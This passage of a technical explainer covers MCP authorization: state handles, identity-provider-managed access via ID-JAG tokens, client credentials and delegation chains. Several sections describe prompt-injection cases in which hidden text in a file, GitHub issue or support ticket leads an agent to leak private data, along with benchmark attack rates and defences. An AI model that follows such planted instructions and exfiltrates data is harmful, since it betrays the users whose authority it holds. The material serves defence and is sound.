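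The change doesn't stop developers from sharing data inside the server, so the first code sample would behave the same way under the new revision. Kodem notes that the reply mix-up in the 1.x TypeScript SDK was most common in stateless deployments, where servers kept no sessions but still reused one object for all requests.

Many tools also need to remember something between calls. Suppose Ana asks for an export of the finance folder that takes ten minutes. The `start_export` tool returns a state handle, an identifier such as `ex_4f9c27`, and the model later passes it to `get_export` as an ordinary argument. The protocol doesn't know what this value means, so the developer has to check who owns it:

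```python
def get_export(request, user, export_id):
    export = exports.get(export_id)
    if export is None or export.owner != user:
        raise NotFound()
    return export.file
```

A long random handle is hard to guess, but it appears in the conversation and possibly in logs. If Ana sends Ben a copy of her chat, he has the handle too. If he tries to use it, the check above returns the same error as for an export that doesn't exist, so he can't confirm that hers exists. If several people should be able to use an export, the server can store a list of allowed users.

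Handles also need an expiry time. If Ana starts the export on Monday and leaves the finance team on Tuesday, the finished file still contains documents that she is no longer allowed to read. The server should delete exports quickly or check her permissions again before returning one.

The TypeScript SDK's experimental tasks had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-111767. According to Cornelißen, the SDK did not tie tasks to the session that created them. The flaw affects only servers that use the `taskStore` feature with versions 1.24.0 to 1.31.0, and updating to 1.32.0 fixes it. The July revision has since replaced these tasks with an extension. Developers who move their own session-based state to that revision should tie it to the verified user, because it no longer has sessions to keep callers' data separate.

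## Who grants access inside an organisation?

Under the ordinary login, Ana decides which servers her assistant may connect to. Her employer owns the files and project plans behind those servers, so it may want to make that decision itself.

Suppose a company has 500 employees and 12 remote MCP servers, each with its own login. If everyone connects to every server, they have to approve 500 × 12 = 6,000 consent pages, or 12,000 if they use both a chat assistant and a code editor. If 50 people leave in a year, somebody has to find and revoke up to 600 connections. Any missed connection can keep working after the employee leaves, because an assistant can renew its token without a new login.

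The ordinary login also lets Ana choose which account to use. She might log in to a planning service with her private account, and her work assistant could then save company figures there. Okta warns of the reverse, where an employee connects a personal Claude account to a work server.

Kilic and gregnr (2026) explain that only an organisation's owners could authorize Claude to use the database service Supabase. A security officer quoted in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* said the alternative was to hand out personal access tokens to the whole team.

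### Moving the decision to the identity provider

An organisation's staff log in through an identity provider, which also holds their groups and roles. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed using the identity provider to control which MCP servers employees can reach. The result is Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension that the protocol's maintainers declared stable on 18 June 2026. Okta calls the same mechanism Cross App Access. The technical rules come from an IETF draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026).

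Suppose the company uses an outside planning service with an MCP server at `https://mcp.planner.example/mcp` and an authorization server at `https://auth.planner.example`. The company's login service, `login.example.com`, is the identity provider. In this example Ana uses the web version of her assistant, which keeps a private key on its own server, because the draft recommends this method only for clients that can keep a secret.

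1. Ana logs in to her assistant through `login.example.com`, which gives the assistant an ID token, a signed statement that she has logged in.
2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks to act for her at the planning service.
3. The identity provider applies the company's policy, for example by checking Ana's groups. If the policy allows the connection, it returns an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement that names the user, the client and the service.
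4. The assistant sends the ID-JAG to the planning service's authorization server, which checks it, finds Ana's account and issues its own access token.
5. The assistant calls the MCP server with the access token.

Ana takes part only in the first step. The request in step 2 is a token exchange, in which the assistant identifies itself with a statement signed with its private key. The other main fields, without the usual encoding, are:

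```
audience=https://auth.planner.example
resource=https://mcp.planner.example/mcp
scope=tasks:read tasks:write
subject_token=<Ana's ID token>
requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
```

If the company lets Ana's group only read tasks, the ID-JAG contains one scope instead of two:

```
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "sub": "ana",
 "email": "ana@example.com",
 "aud": "https://auth.planner.example",
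 "client_id": "https://assistant.example/web.json",
 "resource": "https://mcp.planner.example/mcp",
 "scope": "tasks:read",
 "jti": "9e43f81b",
 "iat": 1796468400,
 "exp": 1796468700}
```

The `jti` field is a unique number for this ID-JAG. The three tokens are easy to confuse, since each is about Ana and the same assistant handles them all:

| | ID token | ID-JAG | Access token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
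| Issuer | The company's identity provider | The company's identity provider | The planning service's authorization server |
| Audience | Ana's assistant | The planning service's authorization server | The planning service's MCP server |
| What it establishes | Ana has logged in | The company lets this assistant act for her at this service | The assistant may call the server's tools |
| Lifetime in the draft's examples | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 24 hours |

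### Checking the ID-JAG

The planning service's authorization server must check the ID-JAG's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. It must also check that `client_id` matches the client that sent the request, so a thief who copies the ID-JAG can't use it without the assistant's private key.

Anthropic tells server operators to keep a separate list of trusted issuers for each customer. If all customers shared one list, the planning service could accept an ID-JAG containing Ana's email address that another customer's identity provider had signed.

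Finding the right account can be difficult. Atlassian reports that identity providers may identify a person by an internal ID, an email address or something else. Model Context Protocol recommends using the `sub` field and falling back on the email address for existing accounts. Services should be careful with that fallback because a company may reassign a former employee's address.

Dynamic registration doesn't work here because every ID-JAG the identity provider issues must contain a client ID that the service already accepts. If the client uses a metadata document, it can use the same ID with both the identity provider and the service.

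### Which companies support it?

The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the MCP server's authorization server all support it. Their own pages describe different stages:

- Okta (2026) made its version, Agent SSO, generally available on 24 August and includes it in its core login plans. Slack describes Okta as the only identity provider that works with the extension in Claude. Descope, another login company, documents a setup for Microsoft's code editor VS Code.
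- Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* still described the feature as a beta in August, for Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. The Model Context Protocol announcement also lists VS Code as a supporting client.
- Supabase made its support generally available in August, while Atlassian describes its own as a private beta. Slack offers it on its Enterprise+ plan. Notion and the search company Exa publish setup instructions for Okta customers.

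In June, Okta (2026) also named Cursor, Docker and Zoom as clients adopting Cross App Access. A company should test its own combination before relying on any of these lists.

### How quickly does removal work?

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says that central revocation takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". This holds for new ID-JAGs, because the identity provider checks its policy each time it issues one. But the identity provider didn't issue the access token, and the draft's flow has no step for telling the planning service to cancel it.

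An unexpired ID-JAG extends access further, because the draft lets a client submit it again for a new access token. Suppose an administrator removes Ana from the planning group at 10:00, just after her assistant received an ID-JAG that lasts five minutes. If the planning service makes no further checks of its own, her access ends at the latest at these times:

| Lifetime of the access token | Latest end of access |
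| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 10:15 |
| 1 hour | 11:05 |
| 24 hours, as in the draft's example | 10:05 the next day |

Anthropic says in its launch post that a company can use short-lived tokens because renewal doesn't interrupt anybody, so a former employee's access ends soon after removal. It describes administrators as choosing the token lifetime, but its instructions for developers leave the choice to the MCP server's authorization server. In Ana's case, the planning service would set the lifetime, so her employer may have to ask for a shorter one.

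The planning service could end access sooner by disabling Ana's account and checking its status on every call. But it can't disable the account until it is notified that she has left, and updates between staff directories can be slow. According to Anthropic, Microsoft's identity provider Entra sends directory changes to Claude only every 40 minutes.

Ana's earlier connections are a bigger gap. If she approved an ordinary login to the planning service last year, or created a personal access token there, removing her from the group does not revoke it. A client might also fall back on the ordinary login after the identity provider refuses an ID-JAG, and Ana could then approve the connection herself. Anthropic lets administrators require that a connector use only the identity provider. A company that adopts the extension should turn on this requirement and revoke the older connections. It can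 then remove a test user from the group and measure how long that user's calls keep working.

### What does a wrong group setting expose?

Suppose an administrator wants to connect the 30 people in finance to the planning service but selects all 500 employees by mistake. The assistants of the other 470 people can then connect without further approval. If each employee had to consent individually, a mistaken click on the consent page would connect only that person's assistant.

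The ceiling rule still helps, because every access token belongs to one user and the planning service can apply that user's own permissions. If those permissions are right, the damage is small. It could be larger if the service creates an account for anyone who presents a valid ID-JAG, which the draft allows, and lets new accounts read every project by default.

Scopes may not limit the damage either. Okta's guide for the beta tells administrators to select "Allow all" for scopes, which leaves the planning service or the client to narrow them. It also requires administrators to assign each user to both Claude and the MCP application, so one mistaken assignment may not be enough to connect someone. Anthropic lets administrators choose which permissions Claude may request and narrow them for particular roles. Read access is a sensible starting point for most employees.

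### What is lost without the prompt?

The extension's supporters see the lack of a consent page mainly as an advantage. Okta argues that repeated prompts tire people, who then approve risky permissions without checking them properly. The interviews by Li and colleagues support this.

If the company has switched off the ordinary login, the change also prevents attackers from using a link to trick Ana into approving a stranger's client, because there is no consent page where she could approve it.

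But the prompt also told Ana that her assistant could now reach the planning service. Without that prompt, she may have 12 connected services and know about only three, and somebody who takes over her assistant could use all 12. Claude can wait to request a token until a tool call needs one, which leaves fewer tokens to steal but doesn't reduce what the assistant could request. Companies should connect services according to each employee's role, instead of connecting every service for everyone, and show employees a list of what their assistant can reach.

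For a sensitive service, the identity provider can require the user to log in again or use a stronger login method before it issues an ID-JAG. This check applies only to the connection, so it wouldn't stop a particular payment or deletion an hour later.

### The maintainers' reasons and the objections

The maintainers argue that individual consent leaves security teams with no consistent policy or audit trail. They also think it slows adoption and drives people to fragile workarounds, which fits what happened at Supabase.

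InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports the writer Ehsan Hosseini's criticism that the extension controls connections but not individual actions. The identity provider can decide that Ana's assistant may have `tasks:write`, but it receives no information about whether the assistant then corrects one task or deletes 300. InfoQ notes that the extension's guide also warns about this.

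The limit also affects the audit trail. Okta promises a central record of an agent's actions, but the identity provider is involved only when a client requests an ID-JAG. With a 24-hour access token, one entry in the provider's log could cover a whole day of tool calls, so a company that wants to know what the assistant did also needs the MCP server's log. Okta's comparison table lists "N/A" for Agent SSO under what agents can do, and Okta sells those controls in a separate product.

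Hosseini also notes that companies without a supporting identity provider need another way to log in. The Agentic AI Foundation says that even with such a provider, building the flow into every internal agent is expensive and fragile. A Model Context Protocol interest group, led by employees of Anthropic and Okta, is still collecting problems with token lifetimes, matching accounts and separating customers.

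For the company with 500 employees, these objections don't outweigh the benefit of changing one group instead of tracking down 600 old connections. A team of five with two servers has only ten consent pages to approve, so it can reasonably keep the ordinary login.

### Agents that run without a user

A program that adds up expenses every midnight and writes the total into a report has to run without anyone there to log in. OAuth's client credentials grant lets such a program get a token for itself. McAdams (2025), in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, explains that an early version of the MCP specification mentioned this grant and later revisions dropped it. He proposed restoring it, and it is now an optional extension.

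The job can identify itself with a client secret or, preferably, with a short-lived statement that it signs with a private key:

```
{"iss": "nightly-report",
 "sub": "nightly-report",
 "aud": "https://login.example.com",
 "iat": 1796428800,
 "exp": 1796429100}
```

The authorization server checks the signature with the job's registered public key and returns an access token, which the job sends to the document server as usual. Developers should check the `aud` field in older code, because in July 2026 Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* still set it to the token endpoint's address. The current version requires the authorization server's issuer name.

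A client secret has the usual weaknesses of a static credential. McAdams expected most developers to start with secrets anyway, because existing systems already supported them.

The `iss` and `sub` claims both identify the job, so there are no user permissions to use as *U* in the ceiling rule *E* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *P*. If the document server reads files through an account that can open all 2,000 files, a job with `files:read` may be able to read all of them, even though it needs only eight.

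The company therefore has to write a list of permissions for the job itself. Call this list *A*:

*E* = *A* ∩ *S* ∩ *P*

Here *A* holds nine pairs, eight for reading the expense files and one for editing the report. The job needs the scopes `files:read` and `files:write`, but *A* allows it to edit only the report. The document server or the store has to enforce *A*, because the scopes don't identify particular files.

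Somebody also has to be responsible for the list. If Ana owns the job, the company can require that *A* contain nothing outside her own permissions, so she can't use the job to open files she couldn't open herself. MCP has no such rule, so the company must check this when it registers the job and again when Ana changes teams.

The job's registration should have an expiry date too, such as 31 March. An expiry time on the access token isn't enough, because the job gets a new token every night. Before the registration expires, Ana confirms that the company still needs the job. If she leaves, a colleague takes it over or the job stops. Otherwise the job could keep its access for years after everyone who understood it has left.

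An agent that continues Ana's own work overnight, however, should keep using her authority, so that her permissions still limit it and it loses access when she leaves the organisation. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Claude can do this by using a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider to request new ID-JAGs. A company job shouldn't use her login, because the job would fail when she left and the logs would attribute its actions to her.

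For now, the client credentials extension is mainly useful for programs a company writes itself. In July 2026, the gateway company Zuplo found no client on the protocol's support list that implemented it, and noted that ChatGPT and Claude don't support this kind of login, according to their documentation. The official TypeScript and Python SDKs support the extension, and their current examples name the expected authorization server in advance.

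## What if an agent with valid permissions is misled?

Ana asks her assistant to compare the second-quarter and third-quarter budgets. While searching the finance folder, it opens a supplier's file in which someone has hidden a paragraph addressed to AI assistants. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and calls `share_document` to send the company's cash forecast to an outside address. The document server sends the forecast after confirming that the token is genuine and current, the issuer and audience are correct, the scopes include `files:share`, and Ana is allowed to share that file.

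These checks correctly establish that Ana's assistant is calling with her authority, but the token doesn't record whether the instruction to make the call came from Ana or from the supplier's file. Prompt injection turns the assistant into a confused deputy, and better authentication doesn't help because nobody has impersonated anyone.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker misleading it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes agents that make well-formed, permitted calls and still expose a secret while fixing a bug, or use a powerful tool where a weaker one would do. It recommends per-user authentication with scoped authorization, but only as one of five groups of controls.

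### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that uses GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to an account with one public repository and several private ones. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, where anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report. They then asked the assistant to look at the open issues. It read the planted instructions, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The data included the owner's salary and plans to move abroad.

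Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. The account's credential covered both private and public repositories, so the agent could read private data and write to a public page in one conversation.

GitHub has since added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began blocking secrets such as access tokens in tool calls that involve public repositories. This wouldn't have caught the salary, which doesn't look like a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) let users enable individual tools. Its server also began removing invisible characters and hidden text from issues by default, but visible instructions still reach the agent.

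The December release also added an optional "lockdown mode", which hides content in public repositories if its author doesn't have permission to change the code. This mode would have hidden the planted issue. GitHub notes that it doesn't suit jobs such as sorting bug reports from the public, where the agent needs to read text from strangers.

A flaw in versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 could cause the mode to run its checks for every user of a shared server with the first user's credentials, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026).

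### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from security researchers at General Analysis. A developer asks the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions from an attacker. The MCP server uses the `service_role` database role, which ignores row-level security. The agent reads a private table and writes its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

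Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, although the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. That is technically correct, but it wouldn't reassure a customer, because row-level security doesn't apply to the role the agent was using.

Narrower credentials would have helped in both cases, but not always the same ones:

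| Change to the credential | GitHub demonstration | Supabase demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One repository or project | Prevents the leak, because the private repositories are out of reach | Doesn't help if both tables are in the same project |
| Read-only | Prevents the pull request | Prevents the write to the ticket |
| The user's own credential | Doesn't help, because the agent already had the owner's access | Helps only if the developer may not read the private table |
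| One-hour lifetime | Doesn't help, because the attack happens during normal use | Doesn't help, for the same reason |

Read-only access blocks the route each demonstration used, but the data can still leave through a mail or web tool if the assistant has one. This may be why Supabase still calls prompt injection its main concern in read-only mode.

Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow instructions in the results. The company found that this reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice now is to connect agents only to development databases without real customer data.

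Until August 2026, a Supabase personal access token could do anything its owner's account could. Supabase (2026) then started to offer tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions, but these didn't work with its MCP server until later that year. By December they did. In Supabase's list of the permissions each MCP tool requires, the tool that runs SQL needs read access to "Database" as a whole, and there is no permission for a single table. A scoped token could therefore still read both the tickets and the private table.

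### How easily are models misled?

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) suggests that agents with valid permissions can be misled very easily. It tested four models with 500 crafted attacks each in two kinds of agent. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that decide one step at a time, and 79.05% against agents that plan first. More capable models tended to do worse, because they are better at following complicated instructions.

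Other tests give much lower figures. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's action in 33.23% of 949 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with injected instructions. In a small trial on the same benchmark, reported in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 injections.

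The trial is too small to show that the problem has gone away. Even if the 20 runs were independent, a model that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. The GPT-5.4 test also ran with the model's reasoning switched off, which may have made it easier to mislead. Newer models may resist better, but an operator can't tell from these results how a model will handle an attack written for a particular server.

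### Forty files and a task that needs two

Ana's own permissions, 40 files to read and 12 to edit, are only a ceiling. Least privilege asks what the present task needs, and comparing two budgets needs two files. If *T* is the set of permissions for the task, the assistant should have:

*E* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *P* ∩ *T*

Here *T* holds two pairs, one for reading each budget. Leaving sharing aside, the difference looks like this:

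| What limits the assistant | Files it can read | Files it can edit | Pairs the task doesn't need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's permissions, with both scopes | 40 | 12 | 50 |
| Ana's permissions, with `files:read` | 40 | 0 | 38 |
| The task | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A per-user credential only stops an agent from exceeding its user's permissions. Kilic and gregnr explain that Supabase's centrally managed login, for instance, gives Claude access to the projects and permissions each employee already has. That access may be limited for a junior analyst but could include nearly everything for an administrator.

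If the hostile paragraph is in one of the two budgets, an assistant limited to *T* may still report false figures, or leak both files if it has a way to send them. Somebody also has to determine *T* before the assistant reads anything untrusted, because a model that has already read the paragraph may add what the attacker wants to the list. This is easy for "compare these two budgets" but hard for "find out why travel costs rose", because nobody knows in advance which files matter.

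### Fixed limits

The easiest way to approximate *T* is to set a fixed limit before the work starts. Supabase's MCP server can run queries as a read-only database user and can be limited to one project. Supabase recommends both settings, and addresses generated in its dashboard include them. But the short sample configuration in the server's code repository contains neither, and without the project setting the server can reach every project in the account. A safe default should include both limits, so that a developer has to ask for wider access.

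Upstream services are beginning to offer similar limits in their tokens. Atlassian's *OAuth 2.0 Changelog* (2026) announced resource-restricted tokens in June for developers creating new apps.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule of one repository per session. A program between the client and the server refuses any call that names a different repository from earlier calls in the session. Unlike a token limited to one repository, the rule lets the user work on another repository in a later session without a new credential. It also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other. Since the protocol no longer has sessions, the program needs its own way to detect where one conversation ends and the next begins.

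### Deriving permissions from the request

Shavit's program tries to work out *T* automatically:

1. Before the agent reads any data, a model receives the user's request and the list of available tools. It writes a plan of the tools the task should need, any argument values that the request determines, and any necessary order.
2. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the plan and flags those that don't fit. This takes a few millionths of a second.

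An injected instruction can't enlarge the plan because the model writes it before seeing any outside text. Shavit tested the program on recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The attack figures below count an attack as successful if the program fails to flag the first call that could do damage:

| Checks | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks blocked |
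| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments, but free reading of the user's own data | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The simple list of tools provides most of the protection. Enforcing the order stops a few more attacks but roughly doubles the share of harmless tasks the program blocks, which seems a poor trade for most office work.

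The fourth row differs from *T* in one respect, since Ana's assistant could read all 40 files and the program would check only calls that write something or send it out. This did not weaken security in the test, because nearly every attack did its damage through such a call. Fetching a web page counts as sending, since the address can carry data. When Shavit also exempted page fetching from the checks in the strictest version, the rate of successful attacks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

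A second model can review the flagged calls. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so text hidden in a document reaches the reviewer only if the agent copies that text into an argument. With the checks in the fourth row, the reviewer released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, and took about 3.6 seconds per review.

These figures probably overstate the security and understate the usefulness, because a blocked agent in a recording can't look for another way to finish the user's task or the attacker's. In live runs, AgentDojo tested a simpler defence in which a model selects the relevant tools beforehand. This cut successful attacks to 6.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Shavit doesn't claim to outperform it. An operator could reasonably start with a tool filter and add argument checks for the tools that can do the most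 harm.

### Checking where an argument came from

A list of tools can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs. If Ana asks her assistant to share the budget comparison with the auditor, `share_document` belongs in the plan, and the attacker only has to change the recipient.

AgentCap, a program that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, checks where the recipient's address came from. It runs between the agent and its MCP servers and follows a policy that the operator writes in advance. The policy specifies which sources are trusted, such as the user's request, which are untrusted, such as the text of documents, and which arguments need protection. If the value of a protected argument appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap blocks the call. It would therefore allow the auditor's address, which Ana typed, but block one that appears only in the supplier's file.

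The policy can also require one step before another, such as a balance check before a payment, and forbid an agent from holding two dangerous permissions at the same time. If a call passes, AgentCap issues a permission for that action alone. In the banking example, the permission covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, which has a model write the limits for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but the agent completed only 68.04% of harmless tasks, compared with 78.35% under AgentCap. Progent often rejected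 legitimate values because the model's rules didn't cover them.

The comparison favours AgentCap somewhat, because its developers wrote the policies by hand for a benchmark with known tools and tasks. They ran each test once, and nobody tried attacks designed to defeat the program. Some attacks still succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or an untrusted field unmarked, and a busy developer would probably make more of these mistakes.

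Checks made before a call also don't cover what the call returns. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may rent one read-only cloud machine for up to 20 dollars. The request, price and scope are all permitted, but the provider returns a machine with an administrator's credential. They propose holding back such a result until a program has determined what access it gives. On a test set they wrote themselves, their prototype accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

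### Keeping private data away from outgoing channels

Willison calls the combination behind both demonstrations the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model treats all its input as trustworthy.

Ana's company could give her one assistant that reads finance files and has no sharing, mail or web tools. If she wants to send the comparison to the auditor, she does that herself. The company loses some convenience, but it doesn't need to predict which files each task requires.

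It is difficult to recognise every outgoing channel. In both demonstrations the data left through an ordinary write, one to a pull request and the other to a support ticket. `edit_document` is also an outgoing channel if the supplier can open the edited file. A user can also create the combination by accident. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects an agent to email, customer support and a data warehouse, so a message in one system can lead to a leak from another.

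A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that a program can reach, but only for programs that run inside it. Anthropic warns that MCP servers run outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox, and that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read.

### Should a person approve each action?

Supabase advises users to keep manual approval on for every tool call and to check that no part of the call is hidden off-screen. An approval prompt lets Ana stop a call that would pass a token check, because she knows she never asked to share the cash forecast. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop would by default have asked before publishing the pull request, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

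Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* argues that such prompts provide little real oversight. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic also tested how well people spot dangerous commands. The software site Hyrax gives the results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
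| --- | --- |
| People | 143 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier | 937 (89%) |

People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for individual and team plans, but not for enterprise customers.

There are good reasons to keep human approval despite this evidence. Anthropic tested its own product, and the test covered commands in a coding tool, not MCP calls that share files or move money. The classifier also missed 116 dangerous commands, and Anthropic says that any probabilistic defence will miss some. The same automatic mode did badly in tests by Li and colleagues, though they measured something it wasn't designed for. People also seem to pay attention when a question is worth reading, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

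The number of prompts therefore matters more than whether there are any. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within fixed boundaries. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The document server could allow reading without a prompt, but sharing and deleting should always require one that shows the file and any recipient. Ana would then see perhaps two prompts a day, few enough that she might read them.

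### Does the July revision leave more to developers?

Kale, who builds agent systems that use MCP, argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (September 2026) that the July revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. The protocol no longer has sessions, so a security gateway has to inspect every call instead of only the start of a session. Injected text can plant or read the state handles in a conversation. Servers can also supply small web interfaces for the AI application to display, and an attacker may be able to store a malicious script in one.

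The point about gateways and the warning about stored scripts are sound. But a stolen handle works only if the server doesn't check who owns it, and session IDs already had the same weakness.

The ownership check doesn't help if the misled program is Ana's own assistant. It can present her handle with her token, so the server will treat the request as Ana's. The assistant can then collect the export and pass it on.

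## How can permissions pass along a chain of agents?

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise the third-quarter budget. The assistant passes the job to a summariser, an agent that another team in her company runs at `https://summary.example.com`. The summariser then calls the document server to read the file.

Ana's assistant has `files:read` and `files:write`, so it can read 40 files and edit 12. The summariser should be able to read only one file. Before returning that file, the document server should be able to establish that Ana is the user, that the request came through her assistant and the summariser, and what limits applied at each step.

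### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest method is impersonation, in which the assistant gives its own access token to the summariser. The summariser's call then looks as if it came from Ana's assistant, so the document server's log doesn't record the summariser. Until the token expires, the summariser can read all 40 files and edit the 12.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log an agent's call exactly like an action by the user. Agents that operate websites through a browser have the same problem, because the clicks come from the user's logged-in browser and the website has almost no way to distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

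With delegation, the token names both the user and the agents acting for her. The token exchange standard allows `act` fields inside one another:

```
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "sub": "ana",
 "act": {"sub": "https://summary.example.com",
         "act": {"sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json"}},
 "aud": "https://docs.example.com/mcp",
 "scope": "files:read",
 "exp": 1796468700}
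```

The outer `act` identifies the summariser, which is making the call, and the inner one identifies the assistant that gave it the job.

Suppose the summariser has a fault and requests hundreds of files that nobody asked for:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the log names | Ana and her assistant | Ana, her assistant and the summariser |
| Who gets the blame at first | Ana or her assistant | The summariser |
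| What the company can switch off | The assistant, with all its other work | The summariser alone |

The log would contain the same three names if the cause had been a bad instruction from the assistant or hidden text in a file.

### Each step may only remove permissions

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on fewer permissions than it has, but never more. Let *U* be the set of things Ana may do, *G*₁ the set her assistant receives, *G*₂ the set it passes to the summariser, and so on down to the last agent:

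*G*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁ ⊆ *U*

Here *U* and *G*₁ both hold all 52 of Ana's permissions, and *G*₂ holds only the permission to read the budget. If the summariser called a translation agent, that agent could receive either that permission or none.

This limits what hidden instructions in the budget can do, since the summariser can't edit or share anything. But its summary goes back to the assistant, which has wider permissions. If the summary repeats the instructions, the assistant may follow them. The assistant should therefore treat the summary as no more trustworthy than the file.

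The rule doesn't limit totals either. An agent that may spend 50 cents could allow ten other agents to spend 50 cents each. Together they could spend 5 dollars without breaking the rule.

An agent sometimes answers several people at once. South describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the finance chief can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the chat. It should use only the permissions that everyone in the chat shares. According to South, no widely used protocol supports this.

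### Narrowing a token with or without the authorization server

With token exchange, the authorization server narrows the permissions. The assistant obtains a token that has only `files:read` and works only at the summariser. The summariser exchanges it for one that works at the document server. The company controls every step from one place and can stop an agent by refusing further exchanges. But every step needs an extra request, and every agent must identify itself to the authorization server. Ordinary scopes also can't limit the summariser to one file.

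Other kinds of token let the holder narrow them without asking anyone. Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The document server starts with a secret key `K`, and each code becomes the key for the next line:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "user = ana")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "expires = 11:00")
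s2 = HMAC(s1, "action = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "path = finance/q3-budget.xlsx")
```

1. The document server gives Ana's assistant the first two texts and the code `s1`.
2. The assistant adds the last two texts, calculates `s2` and `s3`, and sends the summariser all four texts with only `s3`.
3. The summariser could add another limit in the same way. To remove the path, it would need `s2`, which it never received.
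4. The document server repeats the calculation from `K`, compares the result with `s3`, and checks that the request obeys every limit.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, points out that any server that can check a macaroon has the secret key and so could forge one. This doesn't matter if only the document server checks macaroons, but several companies can't safely share such a key. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a server can check a token without being able to create one.

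| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who narrows the token | The authorization server | The holder | The holder |
| What another server needs to check it | The authorization server's public key, or a request to that server | The secret key | A public key |
| Limit to one file | Only if the authorization server supports such details | Yes | Yes |
| Ending access early | Refuse further exchanges | Keep a list of withdrawn tokens, or wait for expiry | Keep a list of withdrawn tokens, or wait for expiry |

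South calls ending access early a largely unsolved problem. If Ana disconnects her assistant, she may not know which agents hold narrowed copies of its token. One proposal is to let each token work only a fixed number of times, though the servers that accept it would have to count its uses. Another is the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard through which services notify each other when someone withdraws access.

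### A signature for every step

In the nested `act` example, Ana's company has to trust the authorization server to record the chain correctly. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a record that the user signs. It combines three tokens:

- The user's ID token, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
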